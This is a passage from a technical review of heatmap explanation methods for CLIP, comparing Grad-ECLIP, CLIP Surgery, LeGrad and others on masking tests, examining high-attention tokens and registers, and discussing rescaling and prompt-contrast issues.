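Grad-ECLIP's lead over CLIP Surgery on ImageNet comes entirely from deletion. Zhao and colleagues explain that CLIP Surgery gives nearly the same high value to the whole object, so the first steps of deletion don't remove the most important pixels. With captions, CLIP Surgery drops from second place to second-last. Grad-ECLIP still has the best difference between insertion and deletion, although MaskCLIP does slightly better in deletion (0.152 vs. 0.155) and CheferCAM in insertion (0.210 vs. 0.206).

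The paper gives p-values below 0.001 for most of the comparisons in which Grad-ECLIP leads. The tests behind them pair the steps of two curves, not the images. Neighbouring steps differ by only half a per cent of the pixels and are far from independent, so the p-values overstate the certainty. The size of the difference on 50,000 images is better evidence.

### What the mask does to the image

A half-masked photograph looks unlike anything in the model's training data, so accuracy may fall whether or not the covered pixels mattered. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues raise this objection to insertion and deletion tests in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, presented at a CVPR 2026 workshop. This problem affects absolute scores more than comparisons, since every heatmap method in a test masks the same images. But the methods can mask different pixels, and a map that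 follows a dog's outline exactly leaves a dog-shaped hole, from which a model might still recognise a dog.

The fill that replaces the masked pixels also matters. A black fill removes a white cat from a photograph but leaves much of a black cat in place. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) points out that explanations made by masking are often unstable because they depend on whether the fill is black, noise or blur. Scores computed by masking have the same problem.

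Step size determines how much of a heatmap's ranking affects the score. At 224 by 224 pixels, a step of 0.5 per cent covers 251 pixels, about one 16-by-16-pixel patch. A step of 10 per cent covers about 20 patches, so the order among the hottest 20 has no effect on the score. Coarse steps can therefore hide the difference between two maps that highlight the same object but rank different parts of it highest.

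Smooth maps may have an advantage in the insertion test because they restore a connected piece of the image that the model can recognise, while a map of scattered pixels restores only dots. This matters more when the comparison includes methods that score single pixels than when it is between LeGrad, TextSpan and CheferCAM, which all produce one value per patch and enlarge the same grid.

### Eleven methods on three networks

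Kowsar and colleagues provide data on this last objection. They compared 11 methods on ResNet-50 (a convolutional network), a base vision transformer and CLIP's image encoder, using 5,000 ImageNet images and ten medical datasets. Grad-CAM is the only method they tested that this reference covers in detail, and they didn't test CheferCAM, LeGrad or Grad-ECLIP. They removed CLIP's text encoder, so the results don't cover prompts.

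Most of the other methods differentiate the score with respect to the input pixels. SmoothGrad averages that gradient over noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients averages it along a path from a blank image to the real one, and Guided IG chooses the path by the size of the gradient. Occlusion slides a small square over the image and measures the drop in confidence. The supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* gives the ImageNet scores, of which these are a selection:

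| Method | ResNet-50, insertion | ResNet-50, deletion | Transformer, insertion | Transformer, deletion | CLIP, insertion | CLIP, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.630 | 0.165 | 0.525 | 0.138 | 0.384 | 0.248 |
| Plain gradient | 0.187 | 0.086 | 0.257 | 0.163 | 0.173 | 0.093 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.564 | 0.083 | 0.406 | 0.142 | 0.360 | 0.067 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.501 | 0.058 | 0.493 | 0.150 | 0.397 | 0.068 |
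| Guided IG | 0.279 | 0.038 | 0.390 | 0.068 | 0.307 | 0.065 |
| Occlusion | 0.248 | 0.073 | 0.354 | 0.192 | 0.289 | 0.145 |

On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM's coarse map is the best of the 11 methods' maps in insertion and the worst in deletion. On CLIP it is second-best in insertion and again worst in deletion. Guided IG, which scores individual pixels, shows the opposite pattern on ResNet-50. Averaging the plain gradient over noisy copies of the image triples its insertion score on that network and barely changes its deletion score. Smooth maps thus seem to do better in insertion, and fine maps in deletion. Reporting both scores, as Zhao and colleagues do, guards against choosing the more flattering test, but the difference between the two scores still mixes opposite biases.

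The overall winner depends on the network. Kowsar and colleagues rank the methods on six measures and average the ranks. On the vision transformer, Grad-CAM ties with Integrated Gradients combined with SmoothGrad at 3.33. On CLIP, a variant of Integrated Gradients called IG-IDGI leads with 3.33, and Grad-CAM is third with 3.67. For ResNet-50, the main paper gives Grad-CAM an average rank of 2.67, but the average calculated from the scores in the supplement is 4.50, which puts Guided Backpropagation first with 3.83.

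Two of the six measures have identical values in every ImageNet row. One is supposed to measure the model's confidence on partly restored images and the other its accuracy, so a copying error is likely, and the average counts the same values twice. Counting them once breaks the tie on the vision transformer, giving the combined method an average of 3.6 and Grad-CAM 3.8. On CLIP, Grad-CAM's average worsens to 4.2.

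The ranking doesn't carry over to medical images either. On ResNet-50, a different method leads in almost every medical field, and Grad-CAM falls to 7.78 on CT scans. On the transformer, Grad-CAM comes first overall, but not on skin images or ultrasound. On CLIP, occlusion comes first overall, although it ranked in the middle on ImageNet. Some of these changes may be due to the networks, since the medical "vision transformer" is MedViT, which mixes convolution with attention. The ultrasound dataset also has only 156 test images.

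Kowsar and colleagues also found that stability is separate from faithfulness. When they added slight noise to the image, Grad-CAM's map on the transformer changed by 0.40, compared with 0.15 for the method it tied with. In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar instead found Grad-CAM the most stable of four methods. They rotated, shifted, brightened and compressed images, and compared maps only where the predicted class stayed the same. However, they took Grad-CAM's features on ViT-B/16 from the last encoder block, where the patch tokens get no gradient. This could leave the map blank, and a blank map would be perfectly stable. They also warn that a stable map may consistently highlight irrelevant features.

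### FunnyBirds, a test without a fill colour

FunnyBirds addresses the problems of strange images and fill colours because researchers can render its artificial birds without a beak or wing, with the correct background showing instead. This works best if the classifier was also trained on incomplete birds, because otherwise a bird without a beak is still an unusual input.

LeGrad did slightly better than Chefer LRP, the relevance method, when Bousselham and colleagues removed parts of the birds, but worse when they kept only the important parts. LeGrad scored a perfect 1.00 in a test of whether heatmaps leave features with no effect on the prediction unmarked, compared with 0.90 for Chefer LRP and 0.80 for rollout. In a test comparing the marked parts with those that are enough to identify the bird, LeGrad and Chefer LRP scored almost the same, at 0.90 and 0.91 respectively.

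These results support LeGrad's masking scores and come from a test that doesn't share those scores' main weakness. But the test is much coarser, because ranking a handful of body parts is easier than ranking 196 patches.

### Random weights and harmful patches

A fixed bright blob in the middle of the frame can do well in segmentation tests, and it would also do well in masking tests when the objects are centred. Randomisation checks detect such a map by replacing the trained weights with random ones, or training the network on shuffled labels, and comparing the heatmaps before and after. A heatmap that looks the same can't depend on what the network learned. Kowsar and colleagues note that several widely used methods failed earlier checks of this kind.

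Among the methods built for CLIP, M2IB passed a check that randomises the model's weights. Bousselham and colleagues call their FunnyBirds experiment on LeGrad a sanity check, but it keeps the network's trained weights. It shows that LeGrad's map, unlike rollout's, depends on the class. A randomisation check on LeGrad would have to compare the maps numerically, because LeGrad rescales every map to run from 0 to 1, so even a random network produces convincing hot spots.

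A test of sign would ask whether removing patches with negative values raises the score. CheferCAM, LeGrad and Grad-ECLIP set those values to zero, so a researcher would first have to take out the ReLU. Kowsar and colleagues include a measure that could in principle detect wrong signs, called infidelity. It subtracts random noise $e$ from the image $x$ and compares the change that the heatmap $M$ predicts with the change in the model's score $s$:

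$$\mathbb{E}_e\Big[\big(e\cdot M - (s(x)-s(x-e))\big)^2\Big].$$

A patch with the wrong sign predicts a rise where the score falls, which increases the error. But the benchmark rescales every map to between 0 and 1 before scoring it, which removes the signs. The results hardly separate the methods, ranging from 0.090 to 0.101 on the vision transformer. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation have the same insertion and deletion scores but differ by 0.002 here, probably because of the random noise, since Guided Backpropagation changes only how gradients pass through ReLU units and a standard vision transformer has none.

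### Predicting which caption CLIP prefers

If a heatmap explains a model, people who see it should be better at predicting what the model will do. Zhao and colleagues tested this with 34 participants, who saw an image with two captions in each question and predicted which caption CLIP would score higher. They answered five questions without heatmaps, then five with a Grad-ECLIP heatmap for each caption. Before each set, they saw a few examples with CLIP's actual scores. Across participants, every image appeared equally often with and without heatmaps, so differences in image difficulty didn't favor either condition.

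Accuracy rose from 67.6 per cent without the maps (115 of 170 answers correct) to 80.0 per cent with them (136 of 170), or about 0.6 more correct answers per person.

Participants always answered the set with maps second. Zhao and colleagues chose this order so that the maps wouldn't influence the answers given without them. But participants had then already seen examples of CLIP's scores and answered five questions before they saw a map, so practice may explain part of the gain. A control group that answered both sets without maps would show how much.

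The statistical evidence is also borderline. The paper reports $t(33) = 1.904$ and $p = 0.032$, which matches a one-sided test, meaning one that looks only for an improvement. A two-sided test gives about 0.066, above the usual limit of 0.05. The study used only ten images and tested no other heatmap method. It suggests that Grad-ECLIP's maps help people predict CLIP's behavior, but can't show that they help more than CheferCAM's or LeGrad's would.

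### Sorting CLIP's errors by object and background

Agarwal and colleagues use heatmaps to find out whether CLIP's mistakes come from the object or the background. Their method, Concept Cluster Importance (CCI), is itself a masking test. It groups similar patch tokens into clusters, seven in their illustrations. For each cluster it then blocks all attention to those patches, in every layer and head, and measures how far the similarity with the text falls. With $\Delta s_k$ for the drop caused by blocking cluster $k$, every patch in the cluster gets the heat

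$$w_k = \frac{\Delta s_k}{\sum_j \Delta s_j}.$$

For example, drops of 0.06, 0.03 and −0.01 become 0.75, 0.375 and −0.125. CCI needs no fill colour because it blocks attention instead of painting over pixels.

In the ImageNet test that Zhao and colleagues used, CCI scored 0.181 in deletion and 0.418 in insertion. The difference between the two scores was 0.237, compared with 0.137 for Grad-ECLIP. CCI measures the effect of removing regions, so we would expect it to do well in a removal test. The scores listed for the other methods match Zhao and colleagues' table, but CCI's deletion test fills the removed areas with random noise, so the comparison is fair only if both papers used the same fill.

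Agarwal and colleagues sorted CLIP's errors by making a CCI map for each wrongly predicted class. They compared the map with automatically drawn masks of the object and the background, and attributed the error to whichever region overlapped the map more. If that was the object, they asked GPT-4o whether the predicted and true classes look alike, as a chimpanzee and a siamang do.

For CLIP's ViT-B/16, the background accounted for 9.1 per cent of the errors on ImageNet, and confusion between similar classes accounted for 46.6 per cent. The model was also tested on CounterAnimals, a dataset that other researchers built to expose reliance on backgrounds. CLIP misclassified 32.1 per cent of the easy images and 46.6 per cent of the hard ones, and the background accounted for 6.2 and 7.3 per cent of those errors, respectively. That is 2.0 background errors per hundred easy images and 3.4 per hundred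 hard ones. By this measure, backgrounds explain only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rate between the two sets.

Accuracy alone can also mislead when the prediction is correct. In one example, CLIP correctly identified a water ouzel, but CCI's heatmap highlighted the surrounding water.

Agarwal and colleagues then built COVAR, a dataset in which they control the background. They took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place every object in 20 settings. Flips, crops, resizing and other variations brought the total to 396,000 images. New backgrounds alone lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy by an average of 23.8 points, and by more than 50 in some classes.

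CCI attributed only 15.6 per cent of the errors on these images to the background. At an accuracy of 52.2 per cent, that is about 7.5 errors per hundred images, far fewer than the 23.8 that the new backgrounds caused. Part of the gap may come from objects that the editing model damaged, but a heatmap also can't highlight something that is missing. If CLIP relies on water to recognise a bird and the bird now stands in a kitchen, the map for the wrong answer may still highlight the bird. Sorting errors by heatmap therefore probably underestimates how much CLIP depends on backgrounds.

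When the objects were smaller, the share of background errors rose to 33.9 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as greater reliance on the background, but CCI's clusters may exaggerate it. Suppose a small object covers 4 of 196 patches, and the hottest cluster contains these 4 and 36 background patches. The cluster's overlap (IoU) is 4/40, or 0.10, with the object and 36/196, or 0.18, with the background. The procedure then attributes the error to the background even if CLIP used only the object.

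They compared 18 versions of CLIP and SigLIP and concluded that smaller patches consistently reduce reliance on the background. For models trained on the DataComp-1B dataset, the share of background errors on small objects was 30.5 per cent with 16-pixel patches and 50.7 per cent with 32-pixel patches. Larger patches also make the heatmap coarser, which could produce the same difference. OpenAI's models don't fit the conclusion, because the version with 32-pixel patches had the smaller share of background errors in seven of COVAR's eight groups of images.

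## Background heat and high-attention tokens in CLIP

Heat on the background can mean that CLIP relied on an object's surroundings, but it can also come from the way a heatmap method calculates heat. Two faults are common in CLIP's maps. Some are reversed, with more heat on the background than on the named object, and others contain scattered hot spots unrelated to the prompt.

### Reversed maps and the empty prompt

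Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, made similarity maps from CLIP's final patch vectors. The maps tended to be reversed, with background patches matching the text better than the object did, in both vision transformers and CLIP's convolutional encoders. Replacing the image encoder with DINO, a self-supervised network whose attention follows objects much better, did not correct them. Li and colleagues also kept CLIP's weights fixed and trained new projections on top, using different ways to pool the patches into one image vector. Average and attention pooling gave reversed maps, while max pooling, which keeps the highest value in each channel, put the heat on the object.

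A likely reason is that training only requires the average of the patch vectors to match the text, so it doesn't control which patches produce the match. CLIP's vision transformers also discard the final patch vectors, so a reversed similarity map shows that these vectors don't reliably locate the object, but it doesn't show that CLIP's score depended on the background.

Li, Wang and colleagues measured the reversal in a second paper, *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2023). They subtracted the average heat on the background from the average heat on the object to get a contrast that can range from −100 to 100. For similarity maps, the contrast was negative, between −9.9 and −27.9, on all five CLIP encoders and all four datasets they tried.

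They blame the reversal on attention that links unlike regions. For each image, they took the patch that best matched the text and measured how much of its last-layer attention fell on the object, which was usually a small share. They argue that the queries and keys come from different learned matrices than the values, and that nothing in training taught the model which patches belong together. But in a reversed map, the best-matching patch is often in the background, so a low share can simply mean that one background patch attends to others like it.

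Li and colleagues made a similarity map for an empty string, which contains only the markers for the start and end of a text. Its spots looked much like those in the maps for real class names. Heat that also appears without a prompt isn't evidence that the image matches the prompt. If every text vector $w$ is the sum of a shared part $c$ and a part $d$ specific to the prompt, a patch vector $u_j$ gets the heat $u_j\cdot c + u_j\cdot d$, and the first term is the same for all prompts.

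*CLIP Tricks You* (2026) points to one possible source of the shared part. It reports that the end-of-text token in the text encoder's last layer attended mostly to the start marker, which is the same in every prompt, and gave only 0.14 of its attention to the words describing the object.

### CLIP Surgery step by step

CLIP Surgery, the method that Li and colleagues propose in the 2023 paper, changes both the attention and the comparison with the text. It first replaces the queries and keys with the values:

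$$O' = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\kappa\,VV^\top\big)V,$$

where $\kappa$ is a scale factor. Patches with similar value vectors now attend to each other. Li and colleagues reason that each token is most similar to itself, which is true of cosines. The formula uses dot products, so a token with a very long value vector could still draw attention from all the others.

Using this attention throughout the network would disrupt later layers, which learned to work with the original outputs. CLIP Surgery therefore runs a second path beside the original one, which stays unchanged. From layer 7 on, the new path computes value-value attention on the original path's tokens and adds the results to a running total:

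$$y^{l} = y^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}'(z^{l-1}).$$

The new path has no MLP blocks. Li and colleagues compared each block's output for the class token with the text vectors of the correct labels, and found that the MLP outputs were further from those vectors than the attention outputs were. The last MLP block's output had a cosine of 0.12 with the correct labels, well below the average for wrong labels.

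The last step removes what the prompts have in common. The published formula multiplies patch and text vectors channel by channel, averages the products over all $N$ prompts, subtracts the average and sums the channels. This simplifies to

$$M_{j,t} = u_j\cdot(w_t - \bar w), \qquad \bar w = \frac1N\sum_{t'}\omega_{t'}w_{t'},$$

with $u_j$ for the patch's vector from the new path, scaled to length one. The weights $\omega$ average one and are slightly higher for prompts that match the image well. For cosines of 0.30 and 0.20, they differ by a factor of only 1.22. TextSpan's subtraction of the average class heatmap has almost the same form.

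Suppose the prompts are "dog", "cat" and "car", with equal weights. A background spot has cosine similarities of 0.25, 0.24 and 0.26 with them, and a patch on the dog has 0.22, 0.15 and 0.14. Before the subtraction, the spot is hotter than the dog patch for the prompt "dog". Afterwards, the spot has a value of 0 and the dog patch has 0.05.

The result depends on the list of prompts. Adding "puppy" to the list would remove part of the evidence for "dog". With a single prompt, the subtraction would leave nothing, so Li and colleagues subtract the map for the empty string instead.

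### Gains by encoder and dataset

The table gives the overlap with the object masks (mIoU, in per cent) for the original similarity map and for CLIP Surgery. ImageNet-S50 is a 50-class version of ImageNet-S.

| Encoder | ImageNet-S50 | PASCAL VOC 2012 | PASCAL Context | COCO 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 28.18 → 66.05 | 17.78 → 53.85 | 16.98 → 38.50 | 10.53 → 29.24 |
| ResNet-101 | 28.17 → 65.51 | 18.06 → 52.51 | 17.52 → 38.03 | 10.66 → 29.89 |
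| ViT-B/32 | 28.05 → 59.24 | 17.56 → 51.14 | 16.37 → 40.10 | 10.15 → 29.22 |
| ViT-B/16 | 27.87 → 62.41 | 17.36 → 55.78 | 15.76 → 46.28 | 9.74 → 35.23 |
| ViT-L/14 | 27.89 → 61.72 | 17.24 → 54.47 | 15.62 → 42.71 | 9.64 → 37.67 |

The gains are large everywhere, but the starting scores are suspiciously similar. On ImageNet-S50, they differ by only 0.3 points across five very different encoders. The 2022 paper chose the best threshold for each image, and the best mask from a reversed map may be the whole image. If the 2023 paper did the same, the starting scores are close to what a method would get by marking the whole image.

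Li and colleagues also compared CLIP Surgery with other heatmap methods on ViT-B/16. They list CheferCAM as "Bi-Modal". The inverted similarity map comes from the 2022 paper, which suggested replacing every value $M$ with $1-M$.

| Method | ImageNet-S50 | VOC 2012 | Context | COCO 2017 | Contrast over the four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity map | 27.87 | 17.36 | 15.76 | 9.74 | −23.4 to −16.7 |
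| Grad-CAM | 28.59 | 17.90 | 16.04 | 9.89 | −18.9 to −11.1 |
| CheferCAM | 43.37 | 30.64 | 24.31 | 18.33 | 4.0 to 8.0 |
| Partial LRP | 46.76 | 31.73 | 25.61 | 21.06 | 6.2 to 11.2 |
| Inverted similarity map | 48.00 | 37.36 | 33.25 | 26.12 | 16.1 to 22.4 |
| CLIP Surgery | 62.41 | 55.78 | 46.28 | 35.23 | 34.3 to 41.6 |

Grad-CAM's maps are reversed too. If the test used the last layer and included the class token, the reversal is expected, because Grad-CAM is then nearly a similarity map. CheferCAM's maps are not reversed but have weak contrast.

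The inverted map outperforms CheferCAM on all four datasets, although it gives the most heat to the patches that match the text least. It localises objects without showing why the image matched the prompt, as did the fixed bright blob that outperformed real methods.

Most of CLIP Surgery's gain comes from the new attention path. On PASCAL Context with ViT-B/16, that path alone raised mIoU from 15.76 to 43.47, and the subtraction added 2.8 points. Using value-value attention in several layers without a separate path left the contrast negative, at −7.73.

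### Whether the altered network still explains CLIP

The main objection to CLIP Surgery is that its map comes from a computation CLIP never performs. CLIP doesn't use value-value attention or compare the text with the output of a path without MLP blocks. Li and colleagues reply that they copy every parameter from the official model and train nothing. In their view, methods that add layers or fine-tune on extra data no longer explain the original CLIP. The original path also still produces the same image vector and score.

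Because the weights are fixed, the information in the map must already have been in CLIP, but the score may not have depended on it. Li and colleagues call the original maps faulty because they contradict human perception, but if CLIP had used the background, a map corrected to show the object would be wrong. Masking tests are better evidence of what the score depended on, and in those tests CLIP Surgery did well with class names and badly with captions.

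Some evidence for subtracting the shared component doesn't depend on heatmaps. When Li and colleagues applied the subtraction to CLIP's image-level scores for pictures with several labels, average precision on PASCAL Context rose from 47.09 to 52.61. The shared component therefore interferes with CLIP's scores as well as the heatmaps.

### High-attention tokens and registers

Some hot spots come from the image encoder itself. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) examined DINOv2, the successor to DINO. In its largest version, about 2 per cent of patch tokens had final vectors roughly ten times as long as those of the other patch tokens. These tokens appeared around layer 15 of 40, mostly on plain background patches that looked like their neighbours, and they received much of the class token's attention.

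Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on single tokens to find out what the long tokens contained. A model that guessed a token's position in the image was right 41.7 per cent of the time for ordinary tokens and 22.8 per cent for long ones. But on a dataset of aircraft types, a model given one long token classified the whole image with 79.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 17.1 per cent for an ordinary token. They infer that large models learn to recognise patches with little useful content and reuse their tokens to store information about the whole image.

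*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study and found that some tokens in DINOv2-L drew heavy attention without having unusually long vectors. It also found long-vector tokens in the small OpenCLIP-B, so the problem isn't limited to large networks. In that model, classifying ImageNet images from a single long-vector token gave 69.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 59.2 per cent from an ordinary token and 75.8 per cent from the class token.

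Two other papers on CLIP question whether these tokens mainly store information about the image. Zhou, Jiang and Zhu (2026), in *Improving Visual Discriminability of CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation*, found that abnormal tokens from different images had cosine similarities above 0.98, and concluded that the tokens act mostly as a constant bias. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) likewise describes them as largely independent of the input. The tokens can be mostly constant and still store information about the image, because two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.98 differ by 20 per cent of their length, which leaves room for details that a trained classifier can read.

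Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, traced how these tokens form in DINOv2-L. The affected patches first attended strongly to the class token around layers 13 to 15. Their vectors grew from about layer 17, and the class token began to concentrate its attention on them around layers 18 to 20. Blocking all patches from attending to the class token reduced the average length of the affected vectors from 523 to 124, and their share of the class token's attention from 0.29 to 0.12. According to *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025), the same kind of token in CLIP's ViT-L/14 attends heavily to the class token in layers 9 and 10, then attracts attention from all tokens in layers 11 to 13.

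Darcet and colleagues address this by adding a few register tokens, which are learned, belong to no patch and are discarded at the end. Networks trained with registers had no patch tokens with abnormally large norms, and a single register was enough to clear the visible spots from the attention maps. The zero-shot accuracy of their OpenCLIP model barely changed, from 59.9 per cent without registers to 60.1 per cent with them.

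This requires training a new model. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found a way to treat existing ones. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, they traced the long vectors to fewer than ten neurons in the MLP block of layer 6. They added one blank token and moved those neurons' activity onto it, and zero-shot accuracy stayed at 71.3 per cent. Switching the neurons off instead lowered accuracy by about 20 per cent, so the network relies on these tokens, but they don't have to be part of the image.

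Moving them also improved raw attention as a heatmap. On ImageNet-Segmentation, average precision for OpenCLIP rose from 79.2 to 82.1 and mIoU from 34.7 to 40.0, while pixel accuracy fell from 76.0 to 74.2. LeGrad's average precision on the same images was 82.5, but the two papers report different scores for raw attention, so their set-ups probably weren't identical. Some of LeGrad's advantage over raw attention may therefore come from avoiding these spots. Adding a register changes the network, as CLIP Surgery does, but with a register the modified network produces both the score and the map.

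### How the spots reach each heatmap

Raw attention shows high-attention tokens directly. AttentionCAM only reweights the heads, so it keeps any high-attention token that the heads share. Rollout includes these tokens from every layer where they occur. If all tokens in one layer give a background patch a weight of 0.3, rollout's step for that layer puts at least 0.15 of the total weight on the patch, regardless of the later layers. The steps for earlier layers then spread part of this weight over other patches.

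CheferCAM multiplies attention by its gradient, so a high-attention spot stays in the map unless its gradient is negative or very small. In an example from Bousselham and colleagues, its map for "basket" barely highlighted the basket among many stray points. Grad-ECLIP drops the softmax but still uses query-key products, so it also gives high-attention tokens a large spatial weight. Similarity maps don't use attention, but a token that stores information about the whole image may match the prompt wherever it is in the image.

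LeGrad drops the attention weight, which removes the most direct way for high-attention tokens to produce background heat. Bousselham and colleagues claim that the gradients for these tokens are close to zero, but they give no measurements. In the main paper, they argue that noise which is the same for every prompt produces minimal gradients. This doesn't follow, because a component shared by all text vectors gives a token the same gradient for every prompt, and that gradient can be large.

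Independent evidence indirectly supports the claim for OpenCLIP. If a patch's value vector is near zero, its attention gradient is too. Darcet and colleagues saw the spots in OpenCLIP's key and query maps but not in its value maps. Jiang and colleagues also found that background noise was suppressed in the values. Both groups based their conclusions on object-discovery maps, and neither measured gradients. A direct test would compare the average gradient on high-attention tokens with that on other patches, layer by layer.

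Near-zero gradients would also hide a spot in CheferCAM, since it multiplies attention by the same kind of gradient. CheferCAM can show a spot that LeGrad hides, as in the earlier example of sparse attention, only if the gradients there are small but not negligible.

### Background heat on SigLIP and the blank-prompt correction

Gradients don't always filter out these regions. On SigLIP, LeGrad's maps showed the same background heat for every prompt, as did all the other methods' maps, so the gradients at those positions can't have been close to zero.

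Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) identified one possible cause in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, which used a larger SigLIP encoder inside a model that controls a robot. The same few cells in the attention maps were hot in all three cameras and in every frame. They traced this to SigLIP's learned position vectors, a few of which were far longer than the rest, including one with a length of 313 against an average of 22. The 12 hottest of 256 cells took 31.9 per cent of the attention on the images, compared with 4.7 per cent if attention were spread evenly. They added registers, started them from the outlying position vectors, and replaced those vectors with the average of their neighbours. The attention maps then followed the objects and the robot's grippers.

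These maps showed the attention of a fine-tuned robot model rather than SigLIP's own pooler, so the cause may be different in LeGrad's tests. If the cause is the same, the false heat appears at fixed positions in the frame and falls on background only because objects are usually in the middle.

Bousselham and colleagues set the heat to zero wherever the map for the blank prompt "a photo of" exceeds 0.8. This correction needs no outside data, but it can delete correct heat, because the blank prompt's map may highlight the main subject of a photograph. If a dog scores 0.85 in that map and 1.0 for "a photo of a dog", the correction removes the heat on the dog. Prompts such as "grass" or "sky" are also at risk, because they refer to the background, where SigLIP's false heat tends to be.

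LeGrad's rescaling makes the problem worse. It always sets the hottest point of the blank map to 1, so the correction deletes something even when the blank prompt produced no real hot spot. If the blank map was nearly flat before rescaling, tiny differences determine which areas the correction deletes.

The correction can also leave the object too faint. Suppose a false spot has a value of 1 and the object has 0.4. Deleting the spot doesn't raise the object's value, which stays below the localisation threshold of 0.5. Rescaling the map again after the deletion would fix this case.

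Subtracting the blank map, as CLIP Surgery does for a single prompt, would avoid the sharp cut-off at 0.8. A false spot at 0.9 in both maps would drop to zero, while the dog in the example would keep 0.15. Researchers could measure how much correct heat the deletion removes by counting the annotated object pixels that exceed 0.8 in the blank map.

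## What a heatmap for a text prompt leaves out

A heatmap for CLIP explains one similarity score between an image and a prompt. It doesn't show how high that score is, which other prompts came close, or which word matched which part of the image. These gaps would remain even if a method ranked every patch correctly.

### Prompts for objects that aren't in the image

LeGrad rescales every map to run from 0 to 1, and Li and colleagues build the same step into their definition of CLIP's similarity map. The hottest patch therefore gets a value of 1 even if the prompt names nothing in the image. Suppose a photograph of a dog has four patches, and a method produces these values for two prompts:

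| Prompt | Raw values | Rescaled values |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.02, 0.10, 0.06, 0.02 | 0, 1, 0.5, 0 |
| "zebra" | 0.001, 0.005, 0.003, 0.001 | 0, 1, 0.5, 0 |

The raw map for "zebra" is 20 times weaker, but after rescaling the two maps are identical.

Rescaling can also distort a map for an object that is present. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) found that a few very low values make the rest of a class activation map look hot. If the "dog" map had a fifth patch at −0.30, the other four would become 0.8, 1, 0.9 and 0.8. Setting negative values to zero and dividing by the maximum avoids this, but still gives the hottest patch a 1.

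One remedy is to put all prompts for an image on the same scale. Dividing both raw maps by 0.10 leaves "zebra" with a maximum of 0.05. The difference may be much smaller on CLIP, because its scores for unrelated texts are far from zero. In the two examples from Cui and Fan, the original CLIP scored the wrong caption about half as high as the right one, so if a map's values added up to the score, the wrong caption's map would still have about half the total of the right one's. Gradient maps don't generally add up to the score, so their raw values are an even less reliable sign of a match. Printing the score beside the map would at least let the reader see whether there is a match to explain.

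Some methods can produce a blank map. Zhao and colleagues show a picture of horses, none of them white, in which Grad-ECLIP highlights nothing for the prompt "white". But the ReLU makes a map blank only if no patch has a positive value.

The OpenImagesV7 test used only classes present in each image, so it couldn't detect false heat for absent objects. A few other papers have used absent prompts:

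- *CLIP-DINOiser* (2023) shows examples in which MaskCLIP draws noisy masks for classes that aren't in the picture. Its own method, which refines MaskCLIP's features with help from DINO, produces cleaner ones.
- *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) compares a concept that a class has with one it lacks, such as a blue-grey body and a red face for the indigo bunting. Maps for the missing concept had almost no overlap with the bird. One of the scores keeps a fixed percentage of the hottest patches, so it shows where the heat fell but not how strong it was.
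- *The Role of Background Information in Reducing Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2025) picked three absent objects at random for each of 3,860 COCO images. It used heatmaps to darken parts of the images and then asked LLaVA whether the objects were there. This tests how the maps affect another model's answers, not whether the maps are right.

A more direct score already exists for function words such as "the" and "is". In their Token Activation Map paper, Li and colleagues compute a threshold for each noun's map in an image, average these thresholds, and count any heat above the average in a function word's map as an error. The same procedure would work for absent objects. In the example above, no heat in the "zebra" map would exceed a threshold of 0.05 taken from the "dog" map.

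A model can also use the absence of something as evidence. *What is Missing?* (2026) trained a small network to separate images with a green pixel from images without one. The output for "no green pixel" was positive when the pixel was missing, and ordinary heatmaps struggled to show why because there was nothing to highlight. The paper's solution is to explain that output on an image that contains the pixel. For CLIP, this would mean explaining "an empty street" on a photograph of a street with a car, where the car should lower the score. CheferCAM, LeGrad and Grad-ECLIP would need to keep their negative values to show the car's effect.

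### Explaining one prompt against another

In zero-shot classification, only the differences between scores affect the result. With two prompts and CLIP's scale of 100, the probability of "dog" is

$$p_{\text{dog}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-100\,(s_{\text{dog}}-s_{\text{wolf}})}}.$$

Suppose an image shows a dog with a collar standing in snow, and three regions contribute to the two scores as follows:

| | Body | Collar | Snow | Total score |
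|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| "wolf" | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Difference | 0 | 0.05 | −0.03 | 0.02 |

The body is by far the hottest region in both maps. It disappears when the heatmap explains the difference between the two prompts' scores, because it supports both animals equally. Neither map makes clear that CLIP chooses "dog", with a probability of 88 per cent, because the collar outweighs the snow.

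A heatmap of the difference needs no new method. Both scores are dot products with the same image vector $f$, so

$$s_{\text{dog}}-s_{\text{wolf}} = f\cdot(w_{\text{dog}}-w_{\text{wolf}}).$$

Grad-CAM, CheferCAM, LeGrad and Grad-ECLIP can all use the difference between the two text vectors instead of a single text vector. Positive values then mark evidence for "dog", and swapping the vectors gives the evidence for "wolf".

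Subtracting two finished heatmaps gives a different result. If each map in the example is first rescaled from 0 to 1, the subtraction gives 0.31 for the collar and −0.29 for the snow, so they look almost equally important. Applying the ReLU before subtracting removes any patch that lowers the "wolf" score without changing the "dog" score, even though such a patch favors "dog" over "wolf".

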